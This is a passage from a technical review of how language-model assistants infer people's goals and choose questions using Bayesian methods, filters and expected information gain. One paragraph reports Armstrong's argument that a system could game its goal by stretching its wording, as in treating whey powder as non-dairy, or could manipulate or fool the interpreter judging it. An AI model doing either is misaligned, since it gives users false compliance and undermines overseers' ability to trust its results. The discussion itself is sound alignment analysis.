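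The system predicted users' choices more accurately than the other methods tested. The researchers tested it on 50 users from PRISM and 50 simulated users from the PersonaMem-v2 dataset, scoring its predictions after the first 20 turns. It was right 61 per cent of the time on PRISM and 38 per cent on PersonaMem-v2. The next best method, which keeps a running summary of up to ten bullet points, was right 54 and 30 per cent of the time. When the researchers withheld 80 per cent of the choices on PRISM, a version of the system that uses less compute lost three percentage points, while the running summary lost about nine.

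They also removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Version | Choices predicted correctly on PRISM |
|---|---|
| Full system | 61% |
| Without topic labels | 56% |
| Without long-term memory | 55% |
| Without gradual merging into memory | 55% |
| Without the gate | 51% |

The gate made the biggest difference, so recognizing when a choice is not evidence helped more than any single feature of the memory. None of these versions gave the five hypotheses equal weights, so they don't show how much the Bayesian part contributes. It may contribute little, since five weighted hypotheses without long-term memory did barely better than the bullet points.

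When a system writes preferences as separate sentences, deleting one candidate doesn't delete the others that the same evidence produced. For example, one simulated user's profile marked an interest in classics of African literature as something not to remember. The system learned that boundary correctly, but on the same turn it also wrote hypotheses that the user liked discussing postcolonial literature, and these remained in the final profile.

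### Mixing old candidates with new ones

HyperTrace reuses its five slots. *Tru-POMDP* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2025) instead adds new candidates only when the old ones have lost most of their support. It does this for a simulated household robot that receives vague instructions such as "prepare the kitchen for a party". Each particle combines a guess about the goal (which objects should go where) with a guess about where the hidden objects are now. The language model's confidence in these guesses sets the starting weights.

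When the robot opens a drawer, the filter removes every particle that predicted different contents. Let w be the total weight of the particles that survive. If w is below 0.3, the robot asks the language model for new particles, given the full history of actions and observations, and combines the two sets:

new belief = surviving particles + (1 − w) × new particles

If the surviving particles have a total weight of 0.2, they keep it, and the new particles share the remaining 0.8. The language model is given the contents of the drawer before it writes the new particles, and the program avoids counting that observation twice by adding them without filtering on it again.

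The researchers ran 300 tasks in simulated kitchens. A version that discarded all its candidate goals (particles) and asked for new ones at every step did clearly worse on the hardest tasks and took up to three times as long to plan. A version that kept only the most likely candidate also did much worse. Old candidates are evidently worth keeping, because they carry the results of earlier observations without extra computation.

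The mixing rule treats lost weight as a sign that something is missing from the list, but weight can also be lost when nothing is missing. Suppose the list already contains the correct candidate, and the robot opens a drawer and sees something that rules out candidates holding 80 per cent of the weight. Bayes' rule would divide all the probability among the remaining candidates, whereas the mixing rule gives 80 per cent of it to new guesses. A particle with the right goal can also be eliminated because it has the cups in the wrong drawer. The language model may well propose that goal again, but this isn't guaranteed.

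### Noticing that nothing fits

Tang and colleagues' robot can react to a poor fit because it checks the total weight before rescaling it to 1. Most filters rescale first, which discards that total. With equal priors, likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2 give a posterior of 80:20, and so do likelihoods of 0.0008 and 0.0002. The sum that Bayes' rule divides by is 0.5 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second, so a program has to keep that sum to detect whether any candidate fits.

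A fixed threshold on the sum works for the robot because a drawer either matches a guess or doesn't. It fails for speech because any particular 20-word sentence is extremely improbable, even under the true goal. The program therefore needs a standard for comparison, such as the Unspecified Goal in the role-play method. The joystick robot that returns control when no goal matches uses the direction of movement as its standard.

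Bobu and colleagues use randomness as the standard. They treat β, the number that sets how reliably a person picks the better option, as unknown, and infer it together with the goal. If the person seems to act sensibly under some goal, a high β fits best for that goal. If the person's behaviour looks random under every goal on the list, a low β fits best everywhere, and the robot raises a flag when

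for every goal, the most probable β is below a threshold ε

At β = 0, all goals predict the same behaviour, so the robot's belief about the goal stays at the prior. The robot therefore learns nothing from input it can't explain, instead of learning something false.

The oats, yoghurt and honey from the kitchen example show both the strength and the weakness of this test. For someone making oatmeal or a smoothie, the three items have an average worth of 1, which is what picking at random would give, so the best-fitting β is 0 for both goals. If these were the only two candidates, the machine would raise the flag, while ordinary Bayesian updating would give a confident-looking 50:50. But if parfait is also on the list, its best-fitting β is about 1.2, higher than the 1 the example assumed. The person then looks like a sensible parfait maker, and the test doesn't detect that the face mask is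 missing from the list.

The same thing happened when 12 people guided a real robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot could represent three things they might care about: smooth and efficient movement, distance from the table, and distance from a laptop. When the researchers asked people to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations made the robot confident in the right goal. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot couldn't represent, it correctly had low confidence in every goal.

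Then the researchers changed the starting position, and some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot confidently inferred from those demonstrations that the laptop mattered. Its confidence dropped when it considered all 12 demonstrations, because the others passed close to the laptop. In a separate study, 12 people corrected the arm by pushing it while it moved. Estimating β greatly reduced how much the robot wrongly learned from pushes it couldn't explain, and participants noticed the difference.

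Bobu and colleagues warn that a missing goal becomes harder to detect as the hypothesis space becomes more expressive, because some hypothesis will explain almost any single input. It then takes a lot of varied input to reveal that no hypothesis explains all of it. Few hypothesis spaces are more expressive than sentences from a language model. To explain oats, yoghurt, honey and a walk to the bathroom mirror, the model can offer "eat a parfait while getting ready for work", which fits everything so far. A sensible prior would count against such contrived goals, but a method that has dropped the prior from its weights no longer penalizes them in this way.

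## Choosing questions to ask the person

An assistant that can't tell from watching whether someone is making a parfait or a face mask can ask. A one-word answer to "Are you going to eat this?" would settle it, but there are countless other questions the assistant could ask, and people soon tire of answering them. A Bayesian method chooses a question by working out, for each candidate, how likely each answer is and how uncertain the assistant would still be after hearing it. The assistant then asks the question that would reduce its uncertainty the most on average. This average reduction is called the expected information gain.

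### Measuring a question in bits

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H(goal) = −sum over goals of P(goal) × log₂ P(goal)

Entropy is 0 when one goal is certain and 2 bits when four goals are equally likely. The expected information gain (EIG) of a question is

EIG(question) = H(goal) − sum over answers of P(answer) × H(goal | answer)

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this measure in 1956 for choosing experiments.

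Suppose the person is equally likely to be making oatmeal, a parfait, a smoothie or a face mask, which gives 2 bits of uncertainty. "Will you eat it with a spoon?" gets a yes only for the oatmeal and the parfait. Either answer leaves two equally likely goals, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the question gains 1 bit of information. "Are you going to eat or drink it?" gets a no only for the face mask. A no has probability 1/4 and leaves no uncertainty, while a yes leaves three equally likely goals, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 1.19 bits, so this question gains 0.81 bits.

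The same quantity can be calculated from the answers:

EIG(question) = H(answer) − average over goals of H(answer | goal)

The first term is large when the assistant can't predict the answer. The second term subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the assistant knew the goal. If the person gives the wrong answer to the spoon question one time in ten, the second term is 0.47 bits and the gain falls from 1 bit to 0.53. The answer to "Do you prefer tea or coffee?" may be just as hard to predict, but knowing the goal hardly helps, so the two terms nearly cancel.

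### Who does which part

In 2023 and 2024, researchers tried several ways of dividing this work between a language model and conventional code. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced GATE, which gives all of it to the model. GPT-4 questions a person for five minutes, then reads the transcript and predicts the person's judgements on new cases. The experiments involved 388 people and three topics: which articles people would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. On all three, predictions were better when GPT-4 asked yes/no questions than when it read a paragraph people wrote about their own preferences, although the study was too small to establish this for the topic of stealing bread. GATE doesn't limit the questions or the possible preferences to a fixed set. But it keeps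 no list of hypotheses with probabilities, so nobody can calculate how informative a question should be or check how an answer changed the probability of each possible preference.

In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) did the inference with a conventional Bayesian program. Their system, OPEN, prompts GPT-4 for ten features that might affect which news articles people read, such as whether an article discusses science. OPEN represents a person's preferences as ten weights, one for each feature, and a particle filter estimates them from the person's choices between two options. Each option has two features, which allows 990 questions. The program finds the question with the highest expected information gain (EIG), and GPT-4 puts it into words with two invented articles as examples.

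About 40 people tried each version of the system, and Handa and colleagues tested its predictions on 15 pairs of real articles. OPEN's questions worked better than pairs that GPT-4 chose. Given the same answers, the learned weights also predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did from the transcript. Predictions got much worse when people had to interpret bare lists of features. A designer doesn't have to choose the features for each new subject, but the ten features are fixed once the conversation starts. If none of them is about who wrote an article, OPEN can't learn that someone reads everything by one journalist.

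*Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) also fixes the hypotheses in advance, but has GPT-4 write the questions. A shopper wants one of ten similar products, such as phone cases, and all ten start with equal probability. GPT-4 writes eight yes/no questions and judges whether each answer would be consistent with each product. Ordinary code then picks the question with the highest expected information gain (EIG). In 150 tasks with simulated shoppers, this method did better after three questions than GPT-4 did after four when it chose its own. GPT-4's judgements are all-or-nothing, so one mistake can permanently eliminate the right product.

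*Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) describes PEBOL, a system that keeps a Beta distribution for how much the user would like each item in a fixed list of 100. If the user says they like patriotic films, a model trained to judge whether one text implies another estimates the probability that a film's description implies "patriotic". If that probability is 0.9, the film's α rises by 0.9 and its β by 0.1. The system then picks an item to ask about, and a language model writes a yes/no question about some aspect of it.

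PEBOL tries to find the best item rather than reduce uncertainty about all of them, so most versions don't choose items by uncertainty alone. One version, Thompson sampling, draws a random score for each item from that item's distribution and picks the item with the highest score. An item can therefore be picked because it looks good or because little is known about it. After ten questions to simulated users, Austin and colleagues scored each system by the reciprocal of the right item's rank, counting anything outside the top ten as 0. The best version of PEBOL averaged 0.27 for restaurants, 0.18 for films and 0.17 for recipes, compared with 0.17, 0.15 and 0.16 for Gemini Pro alone. PEBOL needs a fixed list of items, but not a fixed list of aspects to ask about.

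### BED-LLM

The list of hypotheses is open in the method of Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*. The name stands for Bayesian experimental design with large language models. Its model of the conversation is

P(goal, answer | question) = P(goal) × P(answer | goal, question)

The language model supplies the second factor by playing someone with that goal. It could instead predict the answer first and then guess the goal from it. The two routes give the same result in ordinary probability theory, but not with a language model. Choudhury and colleagues chose the first because it only requires entropies over answers, which are short and few. The second requires entropies over goals, and a goal may be a paragraph long, with countless possible wordings.

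BED-LLM begins each turn by asking the model for a varied list of candidates in a single request, with the previous questions and answers in the prompt. It does this because when the researchers drew 200 names independently for a guessing game, most of them were the same few people, including Vincent van Gogh. The model can still propose candidates that contradict the answers, as GPT-4o mini did when it proposed Rosa Parks and Angela Davis after being told that the person was male and associated with civil rights. A filter removes any candidate for which one of the actual answers would have had a probability below 0.2. The method also keeps candidates that survived the previous turn, removes duplicates and weights all the remaining candidates equally.

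Equal weights discard some evidence. A candidate that gives each of three observed answers a probability of 0.25 passes the filter and counts as much as one that gives each a probability of 0.9, although Bayes' rule would give the second about 47 times the weight. But the model already has the answers as input when it proposes candidates, so multiplying by the full likelihoods would count much of the evidence twice.

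The language model next writes up to 15 questions, sometimes after seeing the candidates and a request to split them evenly. For each question, it gives the probability of every answer under each candidate, and the program estimates the gain as

EIG ≈ H(average of the answer probabilities) − average of H(answer probabilities for each candidate)

In an example where the candidates are famous people, "Is this person European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits, while asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01 bits. Piriyakulkij and colleagues' all-or-nothing judgements make the second term zero, so a method like theirs would rate the two questions almost equally. Both terms use the same answer probabilities, so including the second doesn't require estimating any more of them.

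### Twenty Questions and film tastes

The main test was the game Twenty Questions, with 100 targets in each of three categories. A second copy of the language model knew the target and answered, while the questioner knew only the category. These are the percentages of games that GPT-4o won:

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Reason first, then ask | 62 | 63 | 49 |
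| Choose the most even split | 83 | 63 | 40 |
| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |
| BED-LLM without the second term | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| BED-LLM, with the model choosing the question | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| BED-LLM without the filter | 25 | 52 | 19 |

Across six models, BED-LLM won 37 percentage points more games on average than asking directly. The filter made the biggest difference for GPT-4o, since without it the method did worse than asking directly in two of the three categories. A precise calculation helps little when many candidates contradict what the person has already said. All six models date from 2024, and newer ones may choose better questions unaided.

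Twenty Questions is easier than inferring a goal because every target has a name and most questions about it have a clear answer. In a second experiment, OpenAI's o3 turned 200 real users' film ratings into descriptions of their tastes, and a language model played each user. The questioner represented each hypothesis as a paragraph about the user, asked five multiple-choice questions and recommended ten films. The simulated users rated BED-LLM's recommendations higher than those made after direct questioning, but the advantage was smaller than in Twenty Questions. The version without the second term did no better than direct questioning.

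The calculation relies on the language model to predict the person's answers, so Choudhury and colleagues also tested pairs in which different models asked and answered. BED-LLM kept its advantage in Twenty Questions, and its advantage with films was clearest for these mixed pairs. These results are encouraging, but two language models trained on similar text may agree with each other more than either does with a person. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 could stand in for their participants on articles and email addresses but not on moral questions.

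### Training a model to ask

All these calculations take time. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, do them during training, so that the finished model can write its next question without them. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on Twenty Questions. The model writes eight continuations from the same point in a game, and training reinforces those with above-average rewards. One part of the reward is the first question's EIG, calculated as in BED-LLM. The other part covers three turns and gives 5 points for naming the target and −1 for each question that doesn't.

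On new categories, training more than doubled the success rate of the 7-billion-parameter model. The 14-billion-parameter model gained only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. The trained models beat BED-LLM on animals at both sizes but not on plants, and they ran 25 to 36 times faster. The researchers didn't test the two parts of the reward separately, so some or all of the improvement may come from the points for correct guesses.

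Training an assistant on guessing games is useful only if the skill carries over to other tasks. When Hartmann and colleagues had their models question simulated patients and then answer a medical question, accuracy rose from 46.7 to 47.6 per cent for the smaller model and from 54.1 to 54.2 per cent for the larger. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports improvements in unseen domains and on a different information-gathering task, but *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), which trains a model to imitate a Bayesian questioner, reports no comparable transfer to a task left out of training.

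EIG may also be the wrong thing to train for, because it counts all uncertainty equally. Suppose a shopper is equally likely to want pink or blue candles on a cake and has a 10 per cent chance of being allergic to milk. Asking about the candles gains 1 bit and asking about the allergy gains 0.47, so an assistant trained to maximise EIG asks about the candles first. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) instead rewards questions for how much they improve the final result. One version of its assistant trains with impatient simulated users, who stop answering after an unknown number of questions. The researchers expected this to teach it to ask the most valuable questions first.

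Choosing one question at a time can also be shortsighted. "Is this for a party?" may reveal little about which cake someone wants, but a yes makes it sensible to ask about allergies and how many guests are coming. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) therefore scores each question by its immediate reward plus an estimate of how well the rest of the conversation will go. Questions also differ in how hard they are to answer, which the formula ignores. *MAPLE* (Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for informative questions that are easy to answer.

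### Questions that can't reveal a missing goal

A question's EIG depends on the goals already on the list. Suppose the person in the kitchen is making a face mask, but the assistant considers only the three breakfasts, all equally likely. "Are you going to eat or drink it?" would expose the mistake, but the answer is yes for every goal on the list, so the question has an EIG of 0 and the assistant won't ask it. "Will you eat it with a spoon?" has an EIG of 0.92 bits, because the answer is yes for two of the breakfasts and no for the third. The person says no, and the assistant wrongly becomes certain that they are making a smoothie.

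Listing the mask helps only if the assistant gives it a high enough probability. At 1 per cent, the question about eating or drinking yields 0.08 bits, still far less than the question about the spoon. The assistant could also reserve 10 per cent for "something else" and assume that a person with such a goal would be equally likely to answer yes or no to any question. The question about eating or drinking would then yield 0.19 bits and the one about the spoon 0.83.

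Choudhury and colleagues reduce the problem in their film experiment by making the last option of every question "none of the above", so the person can reject all the suggestions. The filter can then remove candidates that made this answer unlikely, and the language model proposes new ones. But the option works only if the question touches on what the list of candidates leaves out. Someone making a face mask can answer "What will you drink with it?" with "none of the above" and still leave all three breakfasts on the list.

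Another remedy is to change the reward during training. The person's goal is unknown in real use, but a developer who trains a model with simulated users knows what each one wants. *RPS* (2026) rewards a model when an answer moves its estimate closer to the user's hidden information. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* counts the separate pieces of information that an answer brings out. Under either reward, a question can earn credit for revealing a goal that the model hadn't proposed. But the reward only covers goals that the simulated users have. If none of them ever makes a face mask, training does little to teach the model to ask whether the food is for eating.

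### When the answer leads to worse guesses

A good question can also produce an answer that the language model can't use. *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning* (Chari and Pattanaik, 2026) studies this with a game in which the learner has to find a hidden rule about numbers from 0 to 100, such as "multiples of 4". The learner picks numbers and is told whether each one fits. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes possible rules as short programs, and a particle filter weights them. When too few good rules remain, Gemini writes more.

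They compared three ways of picking numbers: the number with the highest EIG, a number that fits the current favourite rule (a positive test), and a random number. The table shows how many picks each method needed for seven of the twelve rules. A dash means 50 picks weren't enough.

| Hidden rule | Highest EIG | Positive test | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Powers of 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
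| Odd numbers | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Even numbers below 30 | 17 | 31 | 17 |
| Multiples of 3 or 7 | 8 | – | 13 |
| Remainder of 5 when divided by 9 | 31 | – | 41 |
| One less than a prime | – | – | – |

On simple rules, the most informative picks were the slowest. Chari and Pattanaik explain that these picks tend to be borderline cases whose answers eliminate many rules at once. Gemini then has to write new rules for an awkward set of examples, and it often produces programs that are invalid or too specific. They argue that positive tests keep the examples within a range the model handles well, and suggest that people may be sensible to test what they already believe for the same reason.

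The evidence for this explanation is thin. Random picks were at least as quick as positive tests on all four simple rules, so the results give no special support to testing the favourite. The learner's likelihood, which favours narrow rules after every yes, may be part of the problem. In one game where the rule was "multiples of 4", the learner picked 64 and 32, got a yes to both and became fully confident in "powers of 2". The range contains 7 powers of 2 and 26 multiples of 4, so each yes multiplied the odds of "powers of 2" over "multiples of 4" by 3.7. But the learner picked the numbers itself, and both rules predict a yes for 64 and 32, so the answers shouldn't have favoured either rule. The weighting would make sense if someone were drawing examples from the hidden rule.

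The result is clearer for the complex rules, where high-EIG picks were the fastest or tied for fastest on all six rules that any method found. None of the three methods found "one less than a prime" or "twice a square minus 2" within 50 picks. Chari and Pattanaik conclude that good questions can't make up for a model that almost never proposes the right hypothesis.

With everyday goals, an unexpected answer may improve the model's proposals. If someone mixing oats, yoghurt and honey says they won't eat or drink the mixture, a face mask is an obvious suggestion. The same answer about an unusual mixture of workshop chemicals might leave the model with nothing sensible to propose.

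### Asking an open question

"What are you making?" lets the person name a goal that isn't on the list. Its EIG is also high. If each of the three breakfast makers would name their dish, the question gains the full 1.58 bits, compared with at most 0.92 for any yes/no question. The methods above mostly exclude such questions because a program can't add up the probabilities of every possible reply. It could instead estimate the gain from a sample of replies, as Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest for future work. Even if the program sampled replies only from the listed goals, and so never generated "a face mask", it might still choose to ask the question.

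Experiments with people partly support asking open questions. In GATE, open questions were the strongest method for predicting which articles people would read. When GPT-4 made the predictions in Handa and colleagues' study, open questions also worked far better than choices between pairs, including the pairs with the highest EIG. OPEN did better still by combining chosen pairs with learned weights, but it can't use open answers, so the study didn't test open questions with Bayesian inference. Some participants found the open questions repetitive, and one felt the chatbot had "its own 'agenda'".

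People can't always answer an open question accurately either. One participant in Li and colleagues' study wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Handa and colleagues asked people to rank the ten features by importance, and the rankings predicted their choices of articles worse than the learned weights did. People may be better at naming the kind of thing they want than at saying how much each part of it matters.

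This suggests starting with an open question and using closed ones for the details. A shopper can quickly say they want "a birthday cake", and a few choices between specific cakes may then show how much more they would pay for one without dairy. If the answers stop fitting any of the goals the assistant is considering, it can ask another open question, provided the answer is worth the interruption. Ghose and colleagues' cooking robot has to make the same judgment.

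## What knowledge learned from text can add

An assistant can learn about a person's goal from their actions and answers only if it assumes something about how people pursue goals. The methods described so far mostly assume that people are noisily rational, or ask a language model what someone with a given goal would do. The best argument for using a language model is that it is trained on human writing, which is full of assumptions about why people do things, and it can apply those assumptions in situations that no designer planned for.

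### Behaviour fits too many goals

Even the behaviour of someone who always chooses perfectly fits more than one reward function. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this problem in both inverse reinforcement learning and the branch of economics that estimates preferences from sequences of choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) works out what behaviour leaves unknown. Suppose someone gets a bonus for entering the kitchen and loses it on leaving, with an adjustment for the delay. This changes their reward function but not the best action in any situation, so no observer could detect the bonus.

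This ambiguity needn't matter much in practice. Rawat and Rust cite a Google Maps model that learned from 110 million trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. But both fields assume that people act to maximize their expected reward, and people are probably better at choosing routes than at many other things.

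Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. If π is what the person would do in every possible situation, then

p(R) = π

An observer who knows π completely still can't work out R, because for any reward at all there is some planner that leads from it to π. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, since the observer already knows what they would do in all of them. For the person making a face mask, all of these pairs predict the same behaviour:

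| Planner | Reward | How a machine would help |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible, with ordinary human errors | High for a face mask | Fetch a bowl |
| The same planner, aiming for the opposite of its reward | Low for a face mask | Hide the oats |
| Indifferent: produces π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing it does matters |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else | Leave them alone |
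| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else | Stop them |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. They also show that if a machine makes no assumptions about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the behaviour gives it at least half the maximum possible regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible result.

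Opposite goals can produce the same action in ordinary life too. In one of their examples, Alice holds a poker hand that loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the odds, that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he does.

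### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Scientists usually deal with absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward gives π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. The degenerate pairs each add only a short instruction to π, such as "ignore the reward", so they are among the simplest pairs that fit. Reversing both the planner and the reward of the sensible pair adds little more than two minus signs, so preferring simpler pairs doesn't separate a goal from its opposite either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as π.

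They also argue that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to record where the person goes wrong. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to separate the effect of this bias on each price from the person's taste for chocolate, which the degenerate pairs don't do.

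That part of the argument is weaker, and the paper presents it as a conjecture. Human behaviour comes from brains that do something like pursuing goals, so the shortest program for π might contain a sensible planner and reward. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer. Physics has a similar problem. A theory could put all of history into the laws of nature and leave the starting conditions empty, yet physicists still prefer simple theories, with good reason. However, switching to another programming language could reverse a lead of a few symbols.

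Helping someone also takes more than prediction. An observer who knows π can predict the person perfectly with any of the five pairs, but has to choose one in order to help. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* argues that the purpose of attributing preferences to people is to satisfy those preferences, and that the best attribution for that purpose need not be the simplest.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't provide these assumptions. They compare this limit to David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case can't settle what ought to be. But people often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share many of these assumptions.

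### Kasparov's two games

Stuart Russell, who helped introduce inverse reinforcement learning, questioned whether the result matters in practice. He argued that it would be ridiculous to conclude that the world chess champion Garry Kasparov was trying to lose when he won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Armstrong agreed about Kasparov, but replied that he had sometimes won by mistake when he was secretly trying to lose to his young daughter.

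Armstrong tells this story in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, an essay from early 2023 or before. He argues that language models have absorbed the missing assumptions from human text, and he tried this on GPT-3 with two prompts. In the first, Kasparov is playing Deep Blue for $700,000 and moves his queen to d3, although d4 would have been better. Asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win, GPT-3 answered that he definitely did and mentioned the money and prestige. In the second, Kasparov makes the same move against his young daughter, whom he is trying to encourage to play. GPT-3 answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game than about winning.

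Since the move is the same, the difference in the answers must come from what GPT-3 had learned about prize money and parents. No designer had to write a rule for either. The test is easy, though, because the second prompt includes what Kasparov was trying to do, which almost reveals the answer.

The answers also rest on assumptions they don't prove, and they seem right to readers who make the same assumptions. A model trained mainly on stories about champions who take bribes might interpret the bad move against Deep Blue as deliberate, and the move alone couldn't show which model was right. The impossibility result therefore still holds, and the language model gets round it by adding information from outside the person's behaviour. An assistant can check its guesses by asking the person, but it then has to assume that people know what they want and report it accurately. Armstrong and Mindermann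 cite evidence that the order of the questions can change how people describe their values.

### Objections to learning assumptions from text

One commenter on Armstrong's essay doubts that a person's true reward function appears in text at all, because it is complex and hard to describe. The commenter adds that passages inferring what someone wanted from what they did are rare and often inaccurate, whereas behaviour is easier to describe. The commenter therefore suggests having the model predict behaviour from goals, then working backwards from the behaviour to the goal. Gelpí and colleagues' method does this with Bayes' rule. Armstrong replied that the model can already infer goals directly from behaviour, and that a user can ask it how to check its guess and what other information it would need.

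The objection is strongest for a machine meant to learn everything a person values. A kitchen assistant only needs a goal such as "make an oat face mask", which is easy to put into words. Models also seem to learn much that people rarely write down. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) tested how well they predict which everyday behaviour Americans consider appropriate, which depends on mostly unwritten rules. GPT-4.5's predictions accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average human judgements and GPT-5's for 91 per cent, and the models were more accurate than nearly all individual people. However, their errors were systematic, so averaging repeated answers wouldn't remove them.

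Armstrong himself raised the problem of grounding, or whether the model's words refer to the right things in the world. A machine could write well about "human flourishing" and still mean something different by it. A commenter replied that text reflects the world, and that "dogs are mammals" is more common than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are in fact mammals. Armstrong answered that a machine with an accurate picture of the world may still do better by stretching the words in which its goal is written. For example, a shopping assistant rewarded for meeting a "no dairy" request would have an easier task if whey powder didn't count as dairy. The commenter thought this could happen only if the system pursuing the goal also interprets it. Armstrong responded that even if the two were separate, the system pursuing the goal could manipulate or fool the interpreter.

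Another commenter repeated the prompts on two versions of GPT-3. The version trained with human feedback gave the same results as Armstrong's, while the original gave a huge range of creative but unhelpful answers. The original may have had the same knowledge, but it was trained only to continue text, and a story about Kasparov can continue in many ways. If feedback makes the answers usable, though, the model's assumptions come partly from the people a company chose to give that feedback and the instructions those people followed, not only from human writing in general.

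### Typical people and particular people

The Kasparov prompts have no correct answers to check GPT-3's against. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's choices with people's own. Researchers showed pairs of life stories to GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life they would prefer. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The model and the people also put similar values on several features of a life, which is good evidence that the model had learned something about what people want.

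A model can do better than people in this comparison just by knowing the most common choice, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.4 understands individuals better than other people do. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer the first of two lives. A model that always picks the first will match a random person 70 per cent of the time, but two random people will match each other only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Knowing the most common choice is useful for a prior, but the assistant still needs evidence from the person to find out whether they are among the 30 per cent who prefer the second life.

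### A small prior and a zero prior

How much evidence it needs depends on the prior. Bayes' rule is easiest to follow here in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio of each observation

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is under one goal than under the alternatives. Suppose the face mask starts with a probability of 1 per cent and the breakfasts share the other 99, so the odds are 1 to 99. Each observation with a likelihood ratio of two in favour of the mask doubles the odds. After six they are 64 to 99, and after seven they are 128 to 99, which gives the mask a probability of 56 per cent. If the mask starts with a probability of zero, no number of these observations can raise it.

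| Prior probability of the mask | Two-to-one observations needed to pass 50% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4 |
| 1% | 7 |
| 0.1% | 10 |
| One in a million | 20 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

A language model's prior can therefore be badly wrong and still be useful. If the prior for a goal is a thousand times too low, ten more observations of this kind make up for it. Stronger evidence corrects the error faster. If someone making a face mask is 100 times as likely as someone with a different goal to carry the bowl to the bathroom mirror, that one trip raises the probability of the face mask from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent.

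The observations have to be independent of each other given the goal. If someone ties back their hair and then puts on a headband, the assistant gets little more than one piece of evidence, because people who do the first often do the second. Even seven good observations may come too late to help if the assistant has already put the mixture in a tall glass.

### What the argument requires

The mask can have a small prior rather than zero only if it is among the candidates. A language model may know a lot about face masks, but the program only updates goals on its list. Fu and colleagues stress that the person's true goal has to be in the set, and the model may never propose a rare goal. A missing goal keeps its prior of zero unless the set is open and the model later proposes it.

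The program then has to keep the goal long enough for the evidence to build up. A mask that starts at a probability of 1 per cent reaches only 7.5 per cent after three observations that each favour it two to one. If a filter then draws ten new particles in proportion to the weights, there is a 46 per cent chance that none of them is the mask. The model may propose it again later, but the mask recovers its earlier support only if the program scores it on all the past evidence, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' word filter does. Ma and colleagues do not claim that their method, which also removes unlikely candidates, will converge on the right goal.

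The likelihood must also be right, at least about which goal each observation favours. If the assistant reads all seven observations backwards, as favouring breakfast two to one, the odds of the mask fall from 1 in 99 to 1 in 12,672, and further evidence misread in the same way makes the error worse. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated mistakes are a particular problem for the noisily rational formula, because under it each repetition counts as further evidence of what the person wants.

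Suppose the person making the mask keeps eating spoonfuls of the yoghurt. The formula would count every spoonful in favour of the parfait. A language model's training text probably includes many descriptions of people snacking while they prepare something else, so the model may predict the spoonfuls under both goals. If it assigns them the same probability under each goal, they don't change the odds.

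## Biases that come in with the language model

The assumption that cooks snack lets a language model disregard the spoonfuls of yoghurt, but some of its other assumptions about people are less accurate. A method that takes its prior, likelihood or simulated users from a language model inherits these assumptions. Researchers have measured several of them, but seldom in experiments on goal inference.

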